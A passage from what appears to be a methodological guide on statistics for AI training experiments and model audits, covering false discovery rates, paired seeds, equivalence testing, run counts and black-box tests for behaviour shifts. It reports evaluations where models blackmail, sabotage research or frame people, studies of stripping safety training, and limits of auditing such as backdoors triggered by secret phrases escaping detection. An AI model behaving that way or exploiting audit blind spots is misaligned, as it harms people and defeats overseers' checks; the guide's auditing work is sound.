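| 3 | Threats | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 4 | Evasion | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 5 | Refusals | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The fourth column estimates what share of the detections would be false if the developer accepted every p-value up to that row. At a cut-off of 0.027, five tests without any real effect would produce 5 × 0.027 = 0.135 false alarms on average. Three behaviours pass that cut-off, so the estimated share is 0.135 / 3 = 0.045. A behaviour's q-value is the smallest number in the fourth column in its own row or any row below it. Flattery has a q-value of 0.045 instead of 0.060 because extending the list to include threats lowers the estimated share.

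At a false discovery rate of 5%, the developer would report changes in deception, flattery and threats. Without a correction, the developer would also report a change in evasion. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, and would leave only deception.

Kim and Choi count a cell as passing if its two-sided p-value is below 0.05 and its q-value is below 0.10. Of the 18 cells that pass, 17 also have a q-value below 0.05, so probably no more than one or two of the 18 are false alarms. However, the cells share models, questions and seed numbers, and the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence between tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version does, but it multiplies the q-values by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/46, or about 4.4, which leaves ten cells below 0.10.

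Correcting for many tests also raises the number of pairs needed. With eight pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0078. If only one of the 46 cells reached it, that cell's q-value would be 46 × 0.0078 = 0.36. At least four cells would have to reach this minimum for any of them to pass at 0.10. A single cell could pass alone with ten pairs. A developer who tests many behaviours but expects only one to change should therefore plan for more pairs.

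Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favour rude, harsh or persuasive answers, using 40 pairs in each of twelve cells. After 80 steps, six cells showed significant transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. A judge that prefers rudeness can make a student more polite than its partner, which they attribute to shifts in the student's output during training. The largest effect, for harshness, was 0.95 standard deviations, but no judge moved the choices implied by the student's answer probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

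Kim and Choi corrected the step 80 p-values across all twelve cells together. For earlier steps, they corrected separately for each of four measures in each cell, which makes 48 corrections, so a few false positives among the earlier results would not be surprising.

### Many students, one judge

In the main experiment, all the pairs in a cell use the same two judges, so sixteen pairs give sixteen observations of how students train but only one of how each judge turned out.

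The seed used to fine-tune a judge can decide the result. Kim and Choi trained Llama students on number lists with eight versions of each judge that differed only in this seed. For the elephant–tiger pair, one version gave a transfer of −0.093 and another +0.092. The average transfer over all versions and animal pairs was +0.001. Transfer was much more consistent with lists of invented words. It was positive in 40 of 42 combinations of judge and animal pair, using the seven versions that the main experiment had not used. Training more students per judge would not have revealed this difference.

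### What a shared seed is worth

If scores in both arms have the same seed variance, and ρ is the correlation between the two runs of a pair,

variance of a paired difference = 2 × seed variance × (1 − ρ).

Pairing leaves the variance unchanged when the correlation within pairs, ρ, is 0, and halves both the variance and the number of runs needed when ρ is 0.5. The sales-dialogue example needed 25 runs per arm to detect a rise of half a point. If ρ were 0.6 for its scores, ten pairs would be enough. Evaluation noise that differs between the two runs in a pair lowers the correlation, even when the training runs match closely.

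A paired test also has fewer degrees of freedom. With three runs per arm, the t multiplier is 4.30 for a paired test and 2.78 for an unpaired one, so pairing lowers the threshold only if ρ is above about 0.58. With eight runs per arm, ρ only has to exceed about 0.18.

Two runs with the same seed and different data can diverge, so the correlation between them, ρ, has to be measured. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, give the same warning about the four seeds they matched across several training sets. In Islam's LoRA experiment, repeating one seed gave almost as much variation as changing it, which would put ρ near zero. Models that share a finished pre-training run, as in the MultiBERTs study, have much more in common.

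Kim and Choi report that the movement common to both runs in a pair has a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times that of the transfer. They don't report the correlation between paired runs, but if this ratio, r, is measured across seed pairs, the correlation is ρ = (r² − 1)/(r² + 1), which gives values from 0.32 to 0.97. The paper doesn't make clear whether the standard deviations are across seed pairs, and the calculation does not apply if they also include differences between cells.

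Subtracting one arm from the other removes the average movement common to both, even when the seeds don't match. In the sloth and lemur experiment, unmatched students would also have moved towards lemurs by about 0.7 in both arms, and subtraction would have cancelled that movement. Matched seeds help only if a seed that produces an unusually large movement under one judge also tends to do so under the other. In this study, the two students in a pair draw their lists with different random numbers, and every run of a model seems to start from the same released weights. Matching the seeds therefore probably helps mostly by giving both students the same prompts.

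### The limit with three pairs

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict rule for judging small improvements when only a few training runs are possible. The researcher trains models with the old and new recipes, using the same seeds for both, and takes the difference in results for each seed. An improvement counts only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero and a two-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05.

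Du tried the rule with three seeds on small classifiers. One sorted photographs into ten categories, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N, a version with human labelling errors in the training data. The other sorted AG News headlines into four categories. Du changed the training by adding label smoothing, which makes a model slightly less certain, either alone or combined with stronger image distortion or random word deletion.

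| Data | Change | Gain in accuracy (points) | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p-value | Welch's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing and distortion | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | Smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | Smoothing and distortion | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
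| AG News | Smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News | Smoothing and deletion | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

No change passes the rule, and none could have, because the two-sided p-value with three pairs cannot go below 2/8 = 0.25. (The values of 0.24 arise because Du estimated the p-values from random sign patterns instead of listing all eight.) Even a gain of 50 points under every seed would have failed. The rule therefore cannot separate real gains from noise with three seeds, though Du presents this caution as an advantage. The two low Welch p-values for AG News may well reflect real improvements. The rule needs at least six seeds to detect any effect, because the p-value with five pairs cannot go below 0.063, although Du expects it to detect moderate effects with five or more.

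Using the bootstrap interval without the sign-flip test would be too lenient. As with the five BERT seeds, the interval lies above zero whenever every difference is positive, and with three pairs, all the differences are positive by chance one time in eight. Five of the six intervals in the table lie above zero.

Du also reports no false positives in two no-change comparisons, one on CIFAR-10 and one on AG News. Both arms used the same recipe and the same seeds, and every accuracy difference was 0.00, with a p-value of 1 under both Welch's test and the new rule. These comparisons show that training was repeatable on Du's computer, but they cannot measure a false-positive rate, because no test can detect a difference between identical numbers. Measuring that rate would require many null pairs in which the two runs have different seeds.

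## How many runs it takes to show that nothing changed

A developer who applied Du's rule to deception with three seeds would find no significant change after any new batch of training data, even a harmful one. But developers often need to show that a change to training did no harm, for example when they want to drop an expensive step.

In the sales-dialogue example, the rise of 0.8 points was not significant. With the variance pooled over both arms, its 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +1.7 points. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a rise equal to half the control rate.

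Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that 108 articles in one psychology journal contained the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result. The practice has continued despite warnings, perhaps because, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* suggests, researchers often need to show that an effect is absent or negligible. A statistical test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero.

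### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a cheaper drug may have to show that it works as well as an existing one. Before the experiment, the researcher fixes an equivalence margin δ, a difference below which the two arms count as the same for practical purposes. The null hypothesis is now that the arms differ by at least δ, and the researcher tries to reject it with two one-sided tests. One asks whether the true difference could be −δ or lower, and the other whether it could be +δ or higher:

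t_lower = (measured difference + δ) / standard error

t_upper = (δ − measured difference) / standard error.

The arms count as equivalent if both numbers exceed the t multiplier for a one-sided 5% test. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one tail. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still about 5% at most, since the true difference cannot be both below −δ and above +δ.

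Knopov and Shvai give an example that passes the equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point. They compared the accuracy of small image classifiers trained with two optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights), Adam and SGD, using ten runs of each with matching seeds. The average difference was −0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.43 derived from the published interval. The two t values are therefore about 2.3 and 2.4, both above the 1.83 required with nine degrees of freedom.

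Their comparison of two learning rates on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, also fails the equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. Across the 25 MultiBERTs models, the two learning rates differed by 0.84 points on average, with a standard error of 0.10. The t value for the upper bound is (1 − 0.84) / 0.10 = 1.6, just short of the required 1.71.

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero | Equivalent within 1 point |
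|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, two optimisers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to +0.77 | no | yes |
| MNLI, two learning rates | 25 | +0.40 | +0.28 to +0.52 | yes | yes |
| SST-2, two learning rates | 25 | +0.84 | +0.67 to +1.01 | yes | no |
| RTE, one or two million pre-training steps | 5 | +4.04 | −1.34 to +9.43 | no | no |

MNLI and RTE both test whether one sentence follows from another. A researcher who looked only at significance would report "no difference" for both the optimisers and the RTE comparison, although the RTE interval is almost eleven points wide. They would report a difference on MNLI, where the learning rate's effect is real but very small. Kaplan's conclusion that Qwen's drift at the 75% dose is within 3 points of zero is also a claim of equivalence, though only about two finished models.

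### A test that could hardly pass

Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training image models that also recognise unfamiliar kinds of images. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. With two runs per method, the average scores were 0.702 and 0.708, and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave a p-value of 0.33.

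Knopov and Shvai calculated how likely this test was to pass. The pooled standard deviation between runs was 0.0080. With two runs per method, the standard error is 0.0080 × √(2/2) = 0.0080, and the t multiplier for two degrees of freedom is 2.92. The 90% interval therefore extends about 0.023 on each side of the measured difference. That is more than twice the margin, so the test would fail even if the measured difference were zero. It can pass only if the runs happen to vary much less than usual, which happened about 3% of the time in a simulation. For 80% power, each method needs about 12 runs, even if the two methods are identical.

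### The formula

The number of runs per arm is

n ≥ 2 (σ² + v) (z_{1−α} + z_{(1+π)/2})² / δ².

Here σ² is the seed variance, v is the average evaluation variance per run, α is the accepted rate of false claims of equivalence, π is the desired power and δ is the margin. With α = 5% and π = 80%, the normal quantiles z are 1.645 and 1.282, so the formula becomes

n ≥ 17.1 × (σ² + v) / δ².

The second quantile is for 90% because an estimate can fall outside the margin on either side, so the 20% chance of failure splits into two tails of 10%. For the image models, the formula gives 17.1 × 0.0080² / 0.01² = 10.9, which rises to 12 with t quantiles. Knopov and Shvai do not trust the formula below five runs and recommend at least five in any case.

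The factor of 17.1 is slightly larger than the 15.7 in the formula for detecting a difference. For the sales dialogues, showing that deception changes by less than half a point takes 27 runs per arm, compared with 25 to detect a half-point change. If the developer cares only about a rise, only the test against +δ is needed, which takes about 20 runs per arm.

These numbers hold only if the true difference is zero. Showing that a small but tolerable effect is within the margin takes many more runs. If the dialogues raised deception by a quarter of a point, half the margin, the test would need about 77 runs per arm. If the two image-training methods differed by the observed 0.0056, the power of the 12-run design would fall from 80% to 36%, and restoring it would take about 42 runs per method.

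Safety scores can also require many runs. For the recipe that varied most, Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between the highest and lowest of five seeds. Five values from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation near 3.9 points. Showing that a further change to that recipe moves the score by less than 5 points would take about 11 runs per arm, and showing that it moves the score by less than 2 points would take about 65. Most of their recipes varied less and would need fewer runs.

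Three runs per method can support a claim of equivalence if they agree closely and the margin is generous. *DACE* (2026) compares a new safety-training method with an earlier one, MAGIC, using three seeds each. Their rates of complying with harmless requests differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.49, and the paper calls compliance "preserved". The 90% interval for the difference is about −0.7 to +0.8 points, which supports equivalence within one point but not within half a point. Because both methods are safety training, showing that safety training itself does not reduce compliance would require a comparison with the model from before that training.

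Three runs provide little information when behaviour varies more between runs. Teke started training three seeds per version of his Turkish chat model because he couldn't tell a better recipe from luck with two, and he stopped interpreting one-point differences. The three runs of one later version failed 59, 46 and 30 identity checks, compared with 38 for the released model. The 90% interval for the new recipe's average is 20 to 70 failures, so the recipe could be much better or much worse than the released model.

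### Checks on real training runs

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on a public collection of 1,000 image classifiers that differ only in seed. The classifiers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.36 points and a long lower tail, with the worst run 8 points below the median. The formula gives 33 runs per arm for a margin of 1 point and 12 for a margin of 1.73.

They drew two separate groups from the collection, ran the equivalence test, and repeated this 5,000 times. All the models share one recipe, so the true difference is zero. At both sizes, the test passed in about 80% of draws. With five runs per arm and the wider margin, it passed 38% of the time, although the formula predicted 12%. Groups that small rarely contain one of the poor runs, so they look less variable than the recipe is.

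They also shifted one group by exactly the margin, the smallest true difference that should not count as equivalent. The groups wrongly passed the equivalence test in at most 5.5% of draws, close to the intended 5%.

In the MultiBERTs data, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. With the same recipe, the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.5 on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE. For a one-point margin, the formula gives the minimum of five runs per arm for MNLI and SST-2 but 636 for RTE. Even a five-point margin on RTE takes 27. For SST-2, 79.6% of draws passed at five runs per arm, close to the predicted 80.1%, but the draws overlap heavily because the collection has only 25 runs.

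Smaller experiments would usually have failed to show that the two optimisers were equivalent. When Knopov and Shvai took every possible set of two pairs from the ten, only 4% passed the equivalence test, and only 7% of the sets of five did. Matching the seeds did not reduce the number of runs needed. The scores of runs with the same seed were slightly negatively correlated, probably by chance, and a new experiment whose size was based on the differences within pairs would need 18 matched pairs, compared with 14 unmatched runs per optimiser.

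### When all runs share one test set

The variance v belongs in the formula only if each run answers its own random sample of questions. Normally all runs answer the same questions, so the variance to use is the observed variance between the runs' scores, s². Adding v would count noise that the comparison does not contain. On SST-2, all 25 models classified the same 82% of the reviews correctly. Their scores therefore varied much less than they would have on separate samples of reviews, and adding v would raise the number of runs needed per method from 5 to 20.

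The saving has a price, because the conclusion then applies only to that test set. Knopov and Shvai write the difference on a particular test set T as

Δ(T) = Δ + d_A(T) − d_B(T),

where Δ is the difference over all the questions the set is meant to represent, and d_A and d_B are the amounts by which this set happens to favour or penalise each method. The number of runs does not appear in those last two terms. Suppose the sales dialogues make a model deceptive about prices, and the test has no questions about prices. A hundred runs per arm would agree that nothing had changed, and the variance between them would give no hint of the problem.

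If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, resampling them, as the Multi-Bootstrap does, or drawing new ones from the pool for each run accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Neither method helps if the pool lacks questions about prices, a gap that only a different kind of test can reveal.

An average over several tests can also hide changes that cancel out. In the comparison of image-training methods, the average AUROC differed by 0.0056, but the differences on the five test sets ranged from −0.012 to +0.028. Those differences may be mostly noise, since each method was run only twice. Even so, showing that two methods are equivalent on average would not show that they are equivalent on any one test set.

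A developer who wants to claim that none of five behaviours changed must pass five equivalence tests. Unlike Kim and Choi's search for any effect among 46 cells, this needs no correction for multiple tests, because each added test makes the claim harder to establish. However, requiring every test to pass reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and the behaviours are independent, all five pass only 33% of the time.

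### Sizing the experiment from a pilot

The formula needs a variance, which usually comes from a pilot. For the image-training methods, it came from two runs of each. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same variance, the 95% interval for that variance corresponds to between 4 and about 430 runs per method, so the figure of 12 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Knopov and Shvai suggest starting with a pilot of four to six runs per method, using the formula to calculate how many runs the experiment needs, and then doing a fresh set of runs. The final test leaves out the pilot runs because including them would make the size of the experiment depend on the data being tested, and the 5% error rate might no longer hold.

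With five pilot runs per method, the whole procedure reached only 60% power on the thousand image classifiers with a margin of 1 point, and 66% with a margin of 1.73 points, instead of the intended 80%. Two-thirds of the pilots gave too low an estimate of the number of runs needed. A variance estimated from a few values is more often too low than too high. Even ten pilot runs have about a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

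A better method is to put an upper confidence bound on the variance into the formula:

upper bound = degrees of freedom × s² / χ²₀.₂₀,

where χ²₀.₂₀ is the value that a chi-square distribution with those degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, the true variance is below this bound in 80% of pilots. With five runs in each of two arms there are eight degrees of freedom, so the variance is multiplied by 8/4.59 = 1.74. In the trial, this raised the power to 78% and 80%.

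| Method, with a margin of 1 point | Power | Average total runs, pilot included |
|---|---|---|
| True variance known | 80% | 66 |
| Pilot variance used directly | 60% | 77 |
| Upper bound on the pilot variance | 78% | 121 |

For the sales dialogues, the eight controls can serve as the pilot. With seven degrees of freedom, the bound is 0.389 × 7/3.82 = 0.71, so a half-point margin requires 49 runs per arm instead of 27. This still assumes that the changed runs vary as much as the controls.

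### Two reports from a developer

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote this safety data in several steps. To see which steps mattered, the researchers left out individual ones, which removed or simplified parts of the data, and retrained the model. They measured misalignment with fictional scenarios in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. One of the results looks like a finding of no change.

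The misalignment rate rose to 2% without the step that improves the users' questions, and to 19% without the step that rewrites the answers. The researchers describe the first result as "within error bars" and the second as a 19-fold difference, so the full recipe must have given about 1%.

The first result is compatible with both no effect and a serious one. If "within error bars" means that a 95% interval for the one-point difference includes zero, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.51 points. The 90% interval then extends to a rise of at least 1.8 points, which would nearly triple the misalignment rate. This hardly affects the main finding, since 19% is far outside that range. But a developer who wanted to drop the question-rewriting step to save money would need a tighter comparison. If the standard deviation across seeds were half a point, it would take 18 runs per arm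 to show that the rate changes by less than half a point.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about weapons of mass destruction without losing useful abilities. They pre-trained pairs of models, one on all the data and the other on data without the harmful documents, and kept the number of training examples equal. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They found "no significant drop" on tests of harmless abilities, but they set no margin for how small a drop had to be to count as no change, and they do not mention repeated seeds.

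The researchers trained models at several filtering strengths, which gives partial repeats. Filtering did not seem to hurt performance on four of the five tests of harmless capabilities. In mathematics, it lowered scores at some strengths and raised them at others, as seed variation would. The comparison could therefore miss a real loss as large as that scatter. A dozen pre-training runs per arm may be unrealistic, but reporting an interval and a margin would at least show how large a loss the comparison could exclude.

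### Choosing a margin for a safety behaviour

A margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. In medicine, there is sometimes direct evidence for where to set it. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain who rate their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They start to report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres, so a smaller difference between treatments arguably does not matter.

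For a safety behaviour, the developer can set the margin by working out how many extra occurrences a change would cause in use. If a model gives a million answers a day in situations like those in the test, a rise of 0.5 percentage points means 5,000 more deceptive answers a day. If the developer could tolerate only 1,000 more, the margin would be 0.1 percentage points, and the sales-dialogue experiment would need about 670 runs per arm instead of 27. The developer may decide that this costs too much, but without those runs the experiment cannot support the claim that nothing changed.

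For fields with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can detect. This makes sense in exploratory psychology, but it sets the wrong incentive for safety, because the developer who trained the fewest models would have the most lenient standard. With only five runs per arm, the sales-dialogue margin would be 1.3 points, more than a third of the control rate.

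Small tolerated changes can also add up. Ten successive changes that each raise deception by 0.4 points would all be within a half-point margin, but together would raise it by 4 points. Comparing each new recipe with a fixed reference recipe, as well as with its predecessor, prevents this.

### Rare and severe behaviour

A margin that suits a common fault can be far too wide for a rare one. If a model attempts blackmail in one answer out of 100,000, a margin of half a percentage point would allow the rate to rise about 500-fold. Severe behaviours therefore need much smaller margins and should be scored separately from mild ones. But to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent answers without a single case.

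The severe behaviour may also be concentrated in a few runs. Suppose a training change has no effect in nine runs out of ten but raises the misalignment rate by 10 points in the tenth. The average rise is one point, twice the half-point margin. There is a 59% chance that none of five runs with the change will be affected, and if the recipe is otherwise stable, the equivalence test will then usually pass. The test's error rate is therefore well above 5%, because the scores are far from normally distributed.

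Knopov and Shvai recommend looking for failed runs before testing the average, and estimating the frequency of failures separately. In this example, 29 changed runs give a 95% chance of including at least one failed run. If the acceptable failure rate is one run in a hundred, the same chance requires 299 runs.

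## Comparing two finished models when retraining is impossible

A regulator that certified a model, or a company that uses one through an API, cannot train a control run and has only the old and new models' answers. It can use these to test whether the two models behave differently, but not whether a training change shifts behaviour on average across seeds. Two tests published in 2025 compare models without access to their weights. One compares scores for a chosen behaviour, and the other compares the text itself.

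### A test that can stop at any time

An auditor rarely knows in advance how many answers a comparison needs, because a large change may be obvious after a hundred prompts while a small one takes thousands. With an ordinary test, checking after every batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets.

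The auditor sends each prompt to both models and gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from the earlier batches how the two models' scores differ. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next batch will show the same difference. Each prompt multiplies the gambler's wealth by

(1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)) / e^ε,

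where ε is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. Suppose first that ε is zero. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, the two φ terms cancel on average, so no strategy can be expected to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to one in 20. The auditor can check after every batch and report a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however long the test runs. If the models do differ and the network learns how, the wealth grows. At a steady 1% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

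The guarantee requires the network to learn only from earlier batches, because a gambler who had already seen the result could always win.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with seven or eight billion weights. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints as they did so. The prompts came from a collection that tends to elicit toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change almost 80% of the time, even in the checkpoints closest to the original.

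Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds to sample the answers, gave a false-alarm rate below 5%. Like the frozen control in *Phantom Gains*, this null comparison leaves out the variation from retraining.

### What the tolerance allows

With ε above zero, the test is designed to detect only changes larger than ε. The size of a change is the largest average difference between φ(old score) and φ(new score) that any permitted network could produce. Dividing by e^ε cancels the gambler's expected profit from any difference up to ε.

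In one experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and writing code. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance between the original Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including temperature. The test detected all five fine-tuned models in all 24 repeats. One of the five, whose tasks included recognising stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained to refuse less.

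In the translation experiments, the tolerance was the change from adding a few worked examples to the old model's prompt. The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| | Old model, simple prompt | Old model, prompt with examples | New model, simple prompt | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B against Aya 8B | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.0072 | Detected in nearly all of 32 tests after 100 samples |
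| Llama 3 70B against Aya 35B | 0.079 | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.0604 | Not detected in 10 tests of up to 600 samples |

The larger Aya model scored 55% higher than the larger Llama. The test did not count this as a change, because adding examples to Llama's prompt had improved its score by almost as much. A user who never adds examples would probably notice the difference. The result can therefore depend on the tolerance, which should reflect how people will use the model.

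A result of "no change detected" is also not proof that the difference is smaller than ε. That claim needs an equivalence test.

Estimating ε is difficult too. When Richter and colleagues measured the distance between Llama 3 and two of its unsafe checkpoints, the estimate kept rising as they used more answers, until they ran out of prompts. An ε estimated from a few hundred answers therefore isn't comparable with one estimated from tens of thousands. The test also needs a scoring function for the behaviour. Richter and colleagues warn that it can miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers.

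### Comparing the text itself

An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour may have changed can compare the wording of the two models' answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether answers from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other model.

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from both sources.
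2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the first source, pairs within the second, and pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the two averages within sources and subtract twice the average between them.
5. Get the p-value from a permutation test that shuffles the answers between the sources.

Real tests use hundreds of answers, but suppose we have only two from each model. The old model answers "I feel fine" and "I feel good", and the new one answers "I am fine" and "I am well". Each model's two answers have the same word in two positions. The four pairs across models match in 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two give 0 and −1.5, so the p-value is 1/3.

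Gao and colleagues tested how well this method detects changes that a provider might make without telling users. Some altered models stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the word choice. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, but power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

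The test is also sensitive to fine-tuning. More than half the time, it could distinguish the original Llama-3 8B from a copy fine-tuned for 42 steps at a very low learning rate, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. This sensitivity is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether anything has changed, but it means the test will flag almost any update, including a harmless one.

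In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one of four Meta Llama models offered by one provider. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, far too many to be false alarms at the 1% level they used. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

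This finding is historical and is not evidence of how the same companies serve models today. It also did not establish why the endpoints differed, since compressed weights and faulty sampling settings can both change the text. A difference in text does not necessarily mean lower quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracies differed.

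Later research examines more closely what "the same model" means. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a model's weights have changed at all, and aims to do so cheaply enough for regular monitoring. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a provider substituting another model and an endpoint drifting while its provider still considers it the same model.

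Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meaning of models' answers instead of the wording. They convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compare how similar one model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to the other model's. They calculate the p-value by shuffling the original answers. Shuffling the similarities would be wrong because each answer contributes to many of them. When they compared several models with GPT-4, only two differed significantly. The others were certainly not identical to GPT-4, so probably either the test had too few answers or the differences hardly affected the meaning. They also found that the results depend on which tool converts the text into numbers.

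None of these tests describes what changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to read about 20 pairs of answers and describe a possible difference between the models. A blinded test then checks each proposed difference on prompts not used to generate it, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of proposals. Separate prompts are needed because a reader can find some pattern in almost any 20 pairs.

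### Two seeds can fail an equality test

A significant difference between two models does not show that their recipes differ. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two models on a range of language tasks, using ten seeds for each model and task. They trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and used LoRA to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small text-generating model. For every pair of seeds, they counted how often the two fine-tuned versions of the same model gave the same answer.

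| Task | Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Answers on which two seeds differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two questions duplicates? | RoBERTa | 92.0% | 0.06 | 4.4% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | Llama | 94.2% | 0.14 | 3.2% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Llama | 84.0% | 0.56 | 9.7% |
| Does a word have the same meaning twice? | Llama | 68.7% | 1.58 | 14.1% |

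(The paper calls the fourth column a variance, but its formula gives a standard deviation.)

In the first row, accuracy hardly depends on the seed, yet models trained with two different seeds disagree on about one question in 23. Each question has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. If the two models are equally accurate, each is right where the other is wrong on about 2.2% of all questions, and these differences cancel in the average.

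These differences also cancel in Richter and colleagues' test, which compares the distribution of scores over all the prompts, but they add up in Gao and colleagues' test, which compares answers to the same prompt. Two seeds of one recipe could therefore easily pass the first test and fail the second. This is an inference, because Bui and colleagues studied short classifications, and Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment compared each model with its original version, not with another seed. But if 42 gentle training steps are often detectable, the difference between two complete runs probably is too.

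Tests based on scores can also report a difference between two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, if the behaviour itself varies between seeds. Fraser and colleagues found two such models that differed by nine points on unsafe requests. With enough prompts, a test with zero tolerance would report that difference as a change.

### A tolerance from control seeds

Distances between control models trained with different seeds could be used to set a tolerance that allows for variation between seeds. Richter and colleagues based their tolerance on sampling settings and prompts, so this would extend their method in a way they did not test.

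The auditor would ask the developer to train several new runs of the certified recipe as controls. The auditor would then measure the distance from the certified model to each control, using the same prompts, scoring function and number of answers, and set ε to the largest distance. If the model under test is another run of that recipe, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among all the distances, so it exceeds the largest of n control distances with probability 1/(n + 1). This probability is 17% with five controls and 5% with 19. The betting test can add up to 5 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

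A model outside this tolerance is evidence that more than the seed has changed, but it does not show what else changed. If the developer cannot or will not train control runs, the auditor can report that the two models differ but has little basis for attributing the difference to the training recipe.

When deciding whether to release a model, the tolerance should be based on how much additional harm is acceptable, like the equivalence margin in the previous section, rather than on variation between seeds. If two runs of the certified recipe can differ by nine points in the share of unsafe requests they fulfil, a tolerance based on seeds could accept a new model that is nine points worse than the certified one. Users would receive those extra harmful answers whether the data or an unlucky seed caused them.

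### Making rare behaviours visible

All these tests struggle with behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers. An auditor who can read the probabilities that both models give to every possible next token has another option, described in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The method exaggerates what training changed. At each step, it takes the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and calculates

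amplified logits = logits after training + α × (logits after − logits before).

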